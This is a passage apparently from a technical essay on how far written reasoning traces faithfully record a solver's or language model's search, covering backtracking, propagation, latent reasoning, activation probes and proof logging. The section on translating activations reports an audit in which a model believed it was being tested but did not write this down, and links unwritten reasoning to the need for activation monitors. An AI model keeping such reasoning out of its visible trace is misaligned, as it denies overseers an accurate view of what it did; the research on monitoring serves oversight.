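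The version of DPLL they start from includes a general backjump, but their transformer uses only the special case that reverses the last guess. After a general backjump, the solver may also record a new conclusion that is not the opposite of any guess. In Phua and colleagues' system, the model writes the same backtrack token whether the software then tries another value at the same level or jumps back over several levels. The token does not identify the target, but the software writes the new state in the next block of the trace.

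Some solvers also restart. They drop all their guesses and begin again at the root, usually keeping constraints learned from failures. Suppose the 4-queens solver had restarted after Q1=1, Q2=3 failed, and had then tried Q1=2. Its word would begin UUDDU. In a depth-first search, this would mean that Q1=1 had no alternatives left below it, so a reader who did not know about the restart would count Q1=1 as refuted even though Q2=4 was still untried.

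Best-first search keeps many unfinished branches and always extends the one that looks most promising, so consecutive steps can be in distant parts of the tree. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm works this way, always moving to the unvisited node nearest to the start. Dutta and colleagues give a construction for it with two layers and a single head, which takes n − 1 steps and writes no returns. Each step contains the next node and the shortest distance found so far to every node. The steps do not list parents, but a reader can recover them, because a node's parent is the node the algorithm was visiting when that node's distance last fell.

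### The cost of naming a return

Once a search stops backtracking in chronological order, each return has to identify its target, but the label can be short. Distinguishing k open choice points needs about log₂(k) bits per return, which is 3 bits for eight choice points and about 10 bits for a thousand. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could name any of the thousand with a single token.

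Recording the target of a return takes fewer bits on average if some targets are more likely than others. Suppose a solver with eight open choice points returns to the latest one 90% of the time, and to each of the others equally often. With an efficient code, recording each target takes about 0.75 bits on average. Strictly chronological backtracking requires no bits for this, because the reader can compute the target.

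This also determines when "Wait, that fails" is enough on its own. Suppose a model writes that sentence after Q1=1 and Q2=3. It could then try Q2=4, or return to the root and try Q1=2. If writer and reader share the rule that a return always goes to the latest guess with an untried alternative, the next guess must be Q2=4 and the sentence needs no addition. Models usually have no such rule. If the model continues with "Try Q1=2", the reader learns where the search went but still cannot tell whether the model had ruled out Q2=4 or overlooked it.

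### What the text has to supply

A single line of text can therefore record a branching search without loss, even if the search does not proceed depth-first. For a reader to recover the domains, the open choice points and the alternatives already tried after every step, the text has to supply the following, except for anything the reader can compute from a rule that the writer reliably follows:

- the variables, their starting domains and the constraints
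- the variable and value of each guess, with some sign that it is a guess and not a forced value
- the values that propagation removes
- the target of each return, whether as a label, a count of upward steps or a restatement of the state there
- whether each branch that the search leaves is refuted or only set aside
- any constraint learned in a failed branch that remains in force after the return

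## Propagation and search that happen without being written

The values that propagation removes are the hardest items in a written search to put into sentences. A text has to name them one after another, but a solver can often remove several at once, and the problem doesn't set an order. After the guess Q1=1 in the 4-queens search, the new queen attacks six squares, two in each remaining column, and a solver can remove these six values in any of 720 orders. The event trace of this search dealt with column 4 first only because its solver happened to wake the rightmost constraints first.

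### Different orders, same result

Standard propagators produce the same final domains regardless of the order in which they run. Apt's *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms* shows that several classic propagation methods are versions of one general algorithm. This algorithm applies a set of functions in any order, each of which can remove values from the domains. It keeps track of the functions that might still have an effect and stops when none can change anything.

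Every run stops at the same result if the domains are finite and each function is inflationary and monotonic. Inflationary here means that the function never puts a value back. Monotonic means that if the domains d contain the domains e, then what the function leaves of d contains what it leaves of e.

To prove this, let e be any set of domains that none of the functions can reduce. The solver starts from the full domains, which contain e. Suppose its current domains d contain e and it applies a function f. Then f(d) contains f(e) because f is monotonic, and f(e) = e because no function can reduce e. So no step removes a value in e. When the run stops, it has reached an irreducible set of domains that contains every other irreducible set. If two runs stop at d₁ and d₂, each contains the other, so d₁ = d₂. An earlier paper by Apt, *The Essence of Constraint Propagation*, has a version of this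 result for endless runs that apply every function infinitely often. Without monotonicity, a run that stops still reaches an irreducible set of domains, but different orders may reach different ones.

The effect of a step can depend on when it happens, even if the final result does not depend on the order. In one of Apt's examples, x can be a or b, and y can be c or d. One constraint allows only the pairs (a, c) and (b, d), and the other allows only (a, d). If the solver starts by checking x against the first constraint, both values survive. If it first uses the second constraint to reduce y to d, the same check then removes a from x.

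The order in a text is partly arbitrary. In the branch Q1=2, the queen at Q2=4 removes row 3 from column 3, so a text has to place that queen first. The six removals after Q1=1, however, do not depend on each other. If a solver makes them one at a time, a detailed trace can record the actual order. If a process makes all six at once, a text that lists them in sequence suggests an order that never existed. In both cases, a reader who only wants the domains at the next choice point loses no information.

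Propagation also rechecks earlier constraints, which is easy to confuse with backtracking. Apt illustrates this with a small crossword to be filled from a list of fifteen words. The crossing of 2 down and 4 across rules out HOSES and LASER for 2 down, because no four-letter word on the list has S as its second letter. If the solver later removes some options for 4 across at its crossing with 5 down, it has to check the first crossing again, because some words for 2 down may no longer fit any remaining word for 4 across. A person would probably describe this as "wait, let me look at 2 down again". But the solver has not undone a guess, and it never needs to make one in this puzzle.

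### What counts as a branch

Arc consistency is the stronger form of propagation that cuts the 4-queens tree from five nodes to three. A constraint between two variables is arc consistent if it allows every value in either domain to be paired with at least one value in the other. A solver that maintains arc consistency removes values that have no such partner until every constraint is arc consistent.

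After Q1=1, forward checking leaves {3, 4} for Q2, {2, 4} for Q3 and {2, 3} for Q4. In column 3, a queen on row 2 would attack both remaining squares of column 4, and a queen on row 4 would attack both remaining squares of column 2. Q3 therefore has no values left, and Q1=1 fails without any guess for Q2. The three remaining nodes are the root, Q1=1 and Q1=2.

The order of the removals affects where the failure first shows up. Suppose the solver starts with column 2 instead. Row 3 there attacks both squares of column 3, so Q2 must be 4. That queen attacks row 2 of column 4 and leaves only row 3, which in turn attacks both squares of column 3. Now column 4 is empty, while column 3 still has both of its values. Two accurate accounts of the same refutation could therefore blame different columns. (If the solver carried on after the first empty domain, it would empty the others too, as Apt's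 theorem requires.)

Some solvers infer even more between guesses. They try each value of each variable provisionally, propagate, and permanently remove the value if a domain becomes empty. At the root of the 4-queens tree, this removes Q1=1 and, by symmetry, Q1=4. The first proper guess is then Q1=2, which succeeds.

| Inference between recorded guesses | Walk through the tree | Nodes | Dead ends |
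|---|---|---|---|
| forward checking | UUDUDDUD | 5 | 2 |
| arc consistency | UDUD | 3 | 1 |
| arc consistency and a trial of every value | UD | 2 | 0 |

The last solver did try Q1=1 and abandon it, but its designers count that as propagation, so the tree contains no dead ends. Whether a step counts as inference or search is a matter of convention, and a solver's convention is at least documented. If a model writes "Q1=1 fails, so try Q1=2", it may have compared the columns as arc consistency does, tried Q2=3 and Q2=4 without writing them down, or remembered that no solution has a queen in a corner. Counting the branches in its text does not distinguish these cases.

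### A transformer that propagates in parallel

Transformers probably do a lot of inference without writing it out, because each layer can process many facts at once. For example, Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer checks all the clauses of a formula in a single pass. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found parallel propagation in a model that had learned it from examples.

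They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles with written solutions. A conventional solver produced these texts by filling in forced digits while it could and otherwise guessing a digit for one of the cells with the fewest options. The texts contain placements, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, and markers for the start of a branch, a failed branch and a solved puzzle, but never the digits that the solver ruled out. The trained model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

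Kniazev and Fijalkow then looked for the missing information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activations. One set of 243 probes predicted whether each digit was already present in each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and was essentially perfect in the middle layers. Another set predicted the digit in each of the 81 cells, with an accuracy of only about 0.8.

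This makes sense because the 243 facts determine every candidate. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. The facts do not determine which cell in a row holds a given digit, but the model can look that up in the text. Probes for each cell's candidates also scored 1.0 in the middle layers, so the model's activations contain the current candidates, which the text leaves out.

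The model also uses this information. Kniazev and Fijalkow took boards on which the model was about to place a digit and altered the activations to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. The model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases. Many of its attention heads focus on particular rows, columns or boxes, or on groups of three. One head in the sixth layer focuses on the central box. When the researchers replaced its output with an average, illegal placements in that box scored higher, while illegal placements in a comparison box scored slightly lower.

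The final layer shows how parallel inference becomes a sequence. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left, and every cell has at least one such neuron. When two cells each have a single candidate left, both deductions are available but the model can write only one next, and it divides its probability about evenly between them. The solver that produced the training data shuffled its forced placements, so the model had no order to learn. Switching off the neuron for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the probability of that placement by 0.59 on average, and the probability moved to the other cell.

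In this model, unlike in most, researchers can compare the state a reader would rebuild from the text with the state inside the network. A reader can work out from the placements which digits are present in each unit, and the probes find the same information in the activations, so the text and the inner state agree on those facts. Most of the probing took place at the end of the clues, before the model had guessed anything, so it is better evidence about propagation than about backtracking. The result also covers only one small model and one puzzle. A general-purpose model that solves a Sudoku in English may organise its work differently.

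### Alternatives that the answer leaves out

A network can also keep alternatives that never appear in its output. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, studied small networks that solve Sudoku without writing intermediate text. Each network revises an internal state for the whole grid, normally 16 times, and then scores each digit for each blank cell. The usual decoder fills every blank with its highest-scoring digit, without checking the cells against one another.

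With this decoder, one of the networks solved 531 of 1,000 hard puzzles. All 469 failures were complete grids that broke the rules. Krishna and colleagues then used a backtracking program that chose among the network's top few digits for each blank and had to obey the rules. It solved 533 puzzles with two digits per blank, 537 with three, and 754 with four. So in 223 puzzles, the printed grid was wrong even though the network ranked the correct digit among its top four in every blank.

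The program accounts for some of this success, since it solved every puzzle without the network's scores when all nine digits were available. Krishna and colleagues also chose the limit of four on the same 1,000 puzzles. The clues alone leave many blanks with four or fewer possible digits, so a network could partly succeed by ranking the excluded digits last. A list of options for each cell resembles a solver's domains, but it does not show which options belong together. It also contains no choice points and no evidence that the network ever pursued one combination and abandoned it.

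Running for longer also helped another network of the same design, which had solved 592 of the puzzles after 16 revisions and 875 after 512. Half of the late solutions arrived after revision 62. In 99% of the late solutions, one of the two parts of the internal state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The predicted grid often changed before the solving step without becoming correct. Those changes might be guesses that the network withdrew, or less organised adjustments.

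### When the leading answer changes

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, interpret such changes as search. They studied Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the model's output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

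Cui and Ye wrote 260 questions with four possible answers each. They ran the model for 30 passes on 25 orderings of the answers, and recorded the probability of each answer after every pass. One question is what starfish are, given that they aren't fish despite their name. The model at first spreads its probability over all the answers, then favours "fish", and finally settles on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a run as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three passes in a row, and a different answer later leads for at least three and is the final choice.

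The model switched from one answer to another in 32% of runs. In 72% of these reversals, the answer it abandoned was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was correct. Runs with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the others. The model took 54% more passes to settle on an answer to the original questions than to versions in which Cui and Ye had replaced the wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones. When none of the answers was correct, the model's probability stayed spread out for all 30 passes.

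The three wrong answers account for 72%, 22% and 6% of the abandoned leaders. These add up to 100%, so either no run reversed away from a correct answer or the count excludes such reversals. With three wrong answers, chance would be a third, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use, though 72% is far above both. Since a reversal ends on the final answer, the runs with reversals were right only about half the time. The comparison of accuracy does not show that reversing helped, because runs with reversals may differ in other ways. Cui and Ye also acknowledge that they tested one model on a small set of artificial questions.

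More fundamentally, a change in the leading answer is not in itself backtracking in the solver's sense. The probabilities don't show that the model drew consequences from "fish", found a contradiction, or returned to an earlier state. Two sources of evidence arriving at different speeds would produce the same curve. Suppose that "fish" has a constant score of 4.5 because it resembles the question, while the score for "echinoderm" starts at zero and rises by one with each pass as the relevant facts come in. "Fish" leads for four passes, and "echinoderm" leads from the fifth onwards. This meets Cui and Ye's definition of backtracking, although the process only adds and compares numbers.

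Cui and Ye suggest a similar explanation, in which the model first makes a fast, approximate match and then corrects it with slower verification. Evidence for a search tree would have to come from the intermediate states. For instance, while "fish" leads, the activations might contain facts that follow only if the starfish is a fish, and those facts might disappear after the reversal.

### Several branches in one vector

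Another approach to unwritten reasoning tries to avoid choosing between branches. Normally, a language model's next input is the token it just picked. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", instead feeds back the vector from which the model would have picked the token. This vector, called a continuous thought, can combine several possible next steps.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, work out how this could perform a search. Their task is to decide which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node by following arrows. Let Vc be the set of nodes within c steps of the start, and let each node v have its own vector uᵥ, at right angles to all the others. They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after c steps is

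t_c = (1/√|Vc|) · Σ uᵥ, where the sum runs over all v in Vc.

The first layer stores the two ends of every arrow next to each other. In the second layer, the current thought attends to all arrows that start from a node it already contains, and adds the nodes at their far ends. A last operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. Each thought extends every branch by one step, so the sequence of thoughts performs a breadth-first search. If D is the longest distance between two nodes of the graph, D thoughts are enough. For a transformer of fixed depth that writes ordinary tokens, the best known result needs steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes, though Zhu and colleagues have not proved that fewer would be impossible.

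Suppose every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, and every wug is a blicket. If the search starts from "dax", the first thought contains dax, wug and zug, each with weight 1/√3. The second adds blicket and gives all four a weight of 1/2. No rule leads on from zug, so that branch is a dead end. The search doesn't have to backtrack from it, because it was following the wug branch at the same time. Zug stays in the sum, and there is no backtracking step that a word like "Wait" could describe.

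A reader who knows the node vectors could recover each set Vc exactly and use the sequence of sets to tell when the search first reached each node. In that sense, a chain of continuous thoughts can itself be a faithful trace. A sentence drawn from one of the thoughts usually leaves out too much to be one. For example, "It is a wug" is true, but it omits zug, its weight, and the fact that the search had reached both. With 20 nodes, naming one of them conveys about 4.3 bits, while specifying which of the 20 the thought contains can take up to 20 bits. A longer text could list the whole set at every step, but it would lose the compactness that made the vector attractive.

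Constraint problems are harder to represent as a sum than this graph task. A branch of the 4-queens search is a combination of guesses, and adding up vectors for single guesses doesn't preserve which guesses belong together. The branches {Q1=1, Q2=3} and {Q1=2, Q2=4} have the same sum as {Q1=1, Q2=4} and {Q1=2, Q2=3}, even though {Q1=2, Q2=3} is illegal. The vector could instead have a separate direction for each partial board. If the solver fills columns from left to right, there are 340 partial boards for four queens and more than 11 billion for ten, counting illegal ones.

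The experiments so far support superposition only in small models trained for the purpose. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on graph questions, and it answered nearly all of them correctly with continuous thoughts. The same network got about 75% when it wrote its steps as text, and a twelve-layer network that also wrote its steps got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. As the construction predicts, the continuous thoughts were most similar to the vectors of nodes that the search could have reached by that step. Among these, the similarity was greater for nodes first reachable at that step.

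But Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found no such search in four ordinary pretrained language models that they fine-tuned to use Coconut on a similar task. Removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first step, which suggests that the models found it in a single pass over the question and then copied it through the later steps.

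They also examined Soft Thinking, a training-free method that feeds back an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, this had almost the same effect as feeding back only the most likely token. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a separate analysis with the same result.

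Models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its thoughts were spread across the correct next step and other possible steps. Wider vectors improved accuracy on such tasks much more than additional layers did, which fits a construction that gives every node its own direction. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pretraining discourages superposition because it trains models to commit to one token in their last layers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of continuous thoughts in chess, treats parallel exploration as a claim that still needs causal tests.

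### Translating activations into text

If part of a search stays in the activations, a tool that translates activations into words could in principle recover it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. He adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

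*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that puts activations into words. One model turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

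This is close to Deransart's scheme for solvers. The first model corresponds to the extraction function E, the second to the reconstruction function I, and training pushes I towards E⁻¹. The main difference is that here a model reads the description. A description can be good enough for that model to rebuild the vector and still mislead a person, like the shifted numbers of the Catalan program. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. They find that the descriptions become more informative as training proceeds, and they check important findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

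The Jacobian lens gives a shorter reading, using a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

To reveal an unwritten search, a translation of a model's activations would have to do more than name the concepts present at one moment. If it contained "Q2=3" and "Q2=4", a reader would still need to know whether these options were still open, already ruled out, or merely values the model had compared. The reader would also need translations from successive steps to see whether the model had returned to an earlier state. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model would be a good test case because its probes already supply the candidates for every cell. A translation of the same activations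 should list those candidates, so a wrong or missing digit would be easy to spot.

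## How long a complete record must be, and what a proof can leave out

A complete record of a search can be extremely long. If a problem has 20 variables with two possible values each, and no branch fails until all 20 have a value, the search tree has 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 nodes. Recording a walk through the whole tree and back to the root, with one letter for each step down or up, takes 4,194,300 letters, not including the reasons for the failures.

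Current models cannot write that much in one response. Claude Fable 5.2 produces at most 128,000 tokens per request, including its thinking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limit for that model. At one token per letter, the walk would fill 33 responses and would be about four times as long as either model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. The deepest full binary tree whose walk fits into one response has depth 14, or depth 10 if each move takes 30 tokens of ordinary prose.

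An agent can spread its work over many requests. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the letters for depth 20 would cost about $168, but each further level doubles the cost, which would reach about $176 million at depth 40.

Propagation usually keeps a search tree far smaller than this, but real searches can still be huge. *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver* (Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström, 2022) describes a solver that placed 88 queens on an 88×88 board. It made 49 million recursive search calls before it found a solution, and its log of the run filled 104 gigabytes. The solution is a list of 88 row numbers, and anyone can verify it without the log by checking that none of the 3,828 pairs of queens attack each other.

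The log is largely a history of how the solver reached its answer, while the 88 numbers are a certificate, which proves the answer correct. For a solvable puzzle, the solution itself is the certificate, so a proof that the puzzle has a solution can leave out every abandoned branch. If the solver claims that its solution is the only one or the best one, the branches matter again because it must rule out the other solutions.

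A solution is a short certificate that a formula is solvable. Worrell (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Resolution*, asks whether unsolvable formulas also have short certificates, and examines one candidate, the resolution refutation.

### A refutation step by step

The exam timetable from the discussion of backjumping contains a small unsolvable problem. With maths on Monday, physics, chemistry and biology have only Tuesday and Wednesday, and no two of them can share a day. Let p mean that physics is on Tuesday, so that "not p" means Wednesday, and define c and b in the same way for chemistry and biology. The rules are six clauses:

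1. p or c
2. p or b
3. c or b
4. not p or not c
5. not p or not b
6. not c or not b

The first three stop two exams from sharing Wednesday, and the last three do the same for Tuesday.

Resolution has one rule. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it derives "A or B", since x is either true or false and so either B or A must hold. As Nordström (2015), in *Proof Complexity Survey with SAT Perspective*, sets out, a refutation starts from the clauses of the formula and ends when it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Here it takes five steps:

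| Line | Derived clause | From lines | What has failed in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | not p or c | 3 and 5 | physics on Tuesday with chemistry on Wednesday |
| 8 | not p | 4 and 7 | physics on Tuesday |
| 9 | p or not c | 2 and 6 | physics on Wednesday with chemistry on Tuesday |
| 10 | p | 1 and 9 | physics on Wednesday |
| 11 | empty clause | 8 and 10 | everything |

The last column shows how this matches a run of plain backtracking. Suppose the solver guesses physics on Tuesday and chemistry on Wednesday. Biology on Tuesday violates clause 5, and biology on Wednesday violates clause 3. Both values of b have failed, so the solver can resolve these two clauses on b. The result, line 7, rules out the combination of the two guesses.

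This works at every node. At a dead end, the current guesses violate a clause. Once both values of a variable have failed, resolving the two violated clauses on that variable gives a clause that the remaining guesses violate. (If one of the two doesn't contain the variable, the remaining guesses already violate it, and no resolution is needed.) At the root no guesses remain, and an empty set of guesses can violate only the empty clause. A failed backtracking search is therefore also a refutation, with its derived lines in the order the solver leaves the nodes. The search tree in this example has 11 nodes, one for each line of the proof.

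Such a refutation is called tree-like because it uses each line only once. Buss's *Proof Complexity* describes DPLL, the procedure that Pan and colleagues' transformer carries out, as a depth-first search for tree-like refutations.

### Reusing a result

If a tree-like refutation needs a derived clause twice, it has to derive it twice. Suppose the university also requires maths or history to be on Monday, and history shares students with all three sciences. The solver tries maths on Monday and finds that the sciences don't fit into Tuesday and Wednesday. It then tries history on Monday and repeats the argument about the sciences.

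A clause-learning solver stores clauses that it derives from failures. If it stored "at least one science is on Monday" after the first failure, it could reject history on Monday at once. The refutation would then use one clause in two places, making it a graph rather than a tree. It could still be written as a numbered list, where the second use only needs to cite the clause's line number.

The saving can be nearly exponential. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, construct unsolvable formulas of size n that have general refutations of size O(n), but whose tree-like refutations all have size at least exp(Ω(n/log n)). They also prove that the gap cannot get much wider, because any formula whose smallest general refutation has size S also has a tree-like refutation of size exp(O(S log log S/log S)).

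A written search that contains only guesses, forced values, failures and returns is in the tree-like class. Pan and colleagues' transformer writes this kind of text, so its traces on such formulas must be nearly exponential in length, whatever order it guesses in. A text that also states general results and refers back to them could be short. A sequential trace can do this, but its writer has to identify what a failed branch shows that also holds outside that branch.

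### Why resolution is bad at counting

Even with reuse, resolution needs very long proofs for some simple facts. The example of three sciences and two days is a case of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n pigeons don't fit into n − 1 boxes if each box holds only one. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the formulas. Worrell gives a compact proof that every refutation for n pigeons has at least 2^(n/21) lines.

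The proof uses only arrangements that leave out one pigeon and give each of the others its own box. In these arrangements, "pigeon 3 is not in box 5" means the same as "some other pigeon is in box 5". So every clause can be rewritten as a list of placements, at least one of which must occur.

Let the weight of a clause be the size of the smallest group of pigeons whose being housed guarantees the clause. The original clauses have weight at most 1, and the empty clause has weight n. A resolution step produces a clause whose weight is at most the sum of the weights of the two clauses it combines, so the first clause to reach weight n/3 has weight at most 2n/3.

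Such a clause must be long. Let w be its weight and take a smallest group of w pigeons that guarantees it. For each pigeon in the group, some arrangement leaves out that pigeon and violates the clause. Giving the left-out pigeon the box of any pigeon outside the group, and leaving that other pigeon out instead, makes the clause true, so the clause must mention the new placement. There are w(n − w) such placements, all different, and this number is at least 2n²/9.

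The last step is to count the long clauses, those with at least n²/8 placements. There are fewer than n² placements in total, so some placement appears in at least an eighth of the long clauses. Fixing that placement satisfies every clause containing it and leaves a refutation for n − 1 pigeons, with at most 7/8 as many long clauses. After n/4 such rounds, 3n/4 pigeons are left, and by the previous step their refutation still contains a clause with at least 2(3n/4)²/9 = n²/8 placements. Since at least one long clause remains, the original refutation had at least (8/7)^(n/4) long clauses, which is more than 2^(n/21).

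The bound is weak for small n, and for 21 pigeons it guarantees only that a refutation has at least two lines. But it grows exponentially and holds for every resolution refutation, however well a solver chooses its guesses. It also applies to any complete history of a failed backtracking search, since such a history contains a refutation.

People avoid the problem by counting. Three exams need three days, and there are only two. A proof system called cutting planes can also count, because its lines are inequalities, which it can add, multiply, and divide with rounding. Each variable is 1 if a certain exam is on a certain day and 0 otherwise. The six variables add up to at least 3, because each exam needs a day, and to at most 2, because each day takes at most one exam. Together these inequalities give 0 ≥ 1, a contradiction. For n exams and n − 1 days, the proof adds up 2n − 1 inequalities.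 Haken mentions extended resolution, which can introduce new variables and also has proofs of polynomial length.

The lower bounds therefore apply only to texts that use certain kinds of step. A model that writes "three exams need three days" has used a step outside resolution. But a short trace that claims to refute a large pigeonhole problem by trying placements and backtracking must have left out most of the branches. The answer "impossible" is still right, but the written steps don't prove it, and the model may have reached it by counting or by recognising the puzzle.

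### What solvers log and how checkers use it

Solvers make mistakes. Gocht and colleagues report that at least 45 of 3,500 claimed solutions in the 2021 MiniZinc Challenge, a competition for constraint solvers, were wrong. Many solvers therefore write a proof that a separate program can check.

For SAT solvers, which work on clauses like the six above, the standard proof format is DRAT. The solver writes out each clause it learns and may also note which clauses it has deleted. It doesn't have to explain how it derived a clause, because the checker can use reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes the clause is false, propagates, and accepts the clause if this leads to a contradiction.

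In the exam example, the log needs only two lines, "not p" and the empty clause. To check "not p", the checker assumes p. Clauses 4 and 5 then force not c and not b, which violates clause 3. With "not p" accepted, clauses 1 and 2 force c and b, which violates clause 6 and confirms the empty clause. DRAT also permits some steps that don't follow from the formula but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Buss points out that this makes DRAT as strong as extended resolution.

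VeriPB is a proof format for inequalities between 0/1 variables, and it combines reverse unit propagation with cutting planes. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) says that reverse unit propagation is a shortcut that drastically compresses many such proofs. When a proof needs explicit arithmetic, a line can refer to earlier constraints by number. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) explains that −1 refers to the constraint derived just before.

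Proof checking can be very rigorous. The build instructions in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) require a SAT solver to write a VeriPB proof. VeriPB then expands the proof into more explicit steps for CakePB, a second checker that is formally verified. *PBLean* (2026) brings VeriPB proofs into Lean 4, a proof assistant, without requiring users to trust the code that reads them.

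Gocht and colleagues use VeriPB for a constraint solver. Whenever the solver backtracks, it logs the statement that its current guesses lead to a contradiction. It adds further lines where a propagation step would not be obvious to the checker. Apart from those lines, a log of the failed branches in the 4-queens search would be:

1. not (Q1=1 and Q2=3)
2. not (Q1=1 and Q2=4)
3. not Q1=1

These three lines still show the failed part of the tree and the order of its guesses, but not the order of propagation. A learned clause often shows less, because it doesn't have to list every guess that was in force.

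Logging is expensive. With 88 queens, the solver took 410 seconds without a log and 3,450 seconds with one, and the checker then ran for almost 17 hours. A famously hard Sudoku needed only 103 search calls, but its log filled 484 kilobytes. Even at four characters per token, that is about 121,000 tokens, close to everything that Claude Fable 5.2 can write in one response. (Gocht and colleagues made their logs easy to debug, with comments and long variable names, so a tighter format would be shorter.)

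Reusing facts also shortens the proof here. For the queens problem, Gocht and colleagues logged each conflict between two values once, as a general fact. Justifying each removal of a value separately, under the guesses active at the time, would have produced a 1.1-terabyte proof with an estimated checking time of 138 days.

### Trimming the history away

Many lines in a log are unnecessary. A trimming program works backwards from the conclusion to remove them. It marks the earlier lines that the conclusion depends on, then the lines those depend on, and so on, and deletes the rest.

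Suppose the aim is to prove only that no 4-queens solution has Q1=1. To check line 3 of the log above, the program assumes Q1=1, which leaves rows 3 and 4 for column 2. Line 1 rules out row 3, so Q2 must be 4. Propagation then forces Q3=2 and leaves no available row in column 4. The check never used line 2, so the program deletes it.

The two remaining lines are a correct proof, but they no longer show that the solver tried Q2=4 as a separate guess. If the program had used line 2 first, it would have deleted line 1 instead, because ruling out Q2=4 forces Q2=3, which also fails. So the same search can produce two different proofs. *Speculative SAT Modulo SAT* (2023) notes that trimming can have different results, and proves that for its own kind of log the trimmed proof is always valid.

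Trimming matters most for very large proofs. *Nonexistence Certificates for Ovals in a Projective Plane of Order Ten* (2020) describes solver runs that produced about 33 terabytes of proofs. After trimming and ordinary file compression, about 3 terabytes remained.

Some recent systems don't record reasons during the search. In *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs* (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026), the solver logs one line for each conflict, stating a combination of conditions that no solution can meet. After the solver finishes, another program deletes the lines the conclusion doesn't depend on and works out reasons for the rest. A formally verified checker then examines the complete proof.

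Flippo and colleagues produced proofs for 27 of 161 competition problems, with a 20-minute limit for solving. The checker accepted all 27, and for 19 of them checking took significantly less time than producing the proof. The reasons in these proofs are valid, but they may have been constructed afterwards and may differ from the ones the solver used.

### Explanations for a human reader

A trimmed proof can still be unreadable. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns introduced step-wise explanations in 2021 to show people how to solve logic puzzles. Each step derives a simple fact, such as the digit in a Sudoku cell, from a few of the puzzle's rules and the facts found so far. Later work extended the method to puzzles that have no solution.

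The program often has several valid steps to choose from, and it chooses for the reader's benefit. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) shows three ways to justify the same 4 in a small Sudoku. One is the simplest, another cites an unnecessary 3 in another corner of the grid, and the third uses different rules from the simplest. Earlier programs searched for the simplest option at each step, which is slow. Bleukx and colleagues instead convert a solver's proof into an explanation.

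Their conversion removes every step about auxiliary variables, which modelling software adds when it translates the user's problem for the solver. It then replaces the solver's constraints with the user's and trims the result. It also deletes every intermediate result that involves more than one variable, and passes its reasons on to the steps that used it. In the exam refutation, line 7 ("not p or c") would disappear. Line 8 would then list clauses 3, 4 and 5 as the reasons physics cannot be on Tuesday. The text would no longer include the guess that chemistry is on Wednesday, although a reader will probably have to try that guess mentally to see why line 8 is right.

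The program can then look for a smaller set of reasons for each step. In the more thorough version, it can pick any of the user's constraints and any earlier fact, whether or not the solver used them. On 100 unsolvable Sudokus, Bleukx and colleagues compared the results with those of the best earlier method:

| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of constraints in the hardest step |
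|---|---|---|
| converted proof, trimmed only | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| converted proof, with reasons minimised thoroughly | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| earlier method, built step by step | 37.2 | 1.2 |

Conversion with trimming alone was about 100 times faster than the earlier method, but the earlier method still found the simplest explanations, and its steps depend least on any solver's run. Bleukx and colleagues measured simplicity only by counting steps and constraints, and did not test how well people understood the explanations.

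### What a supervisor loses

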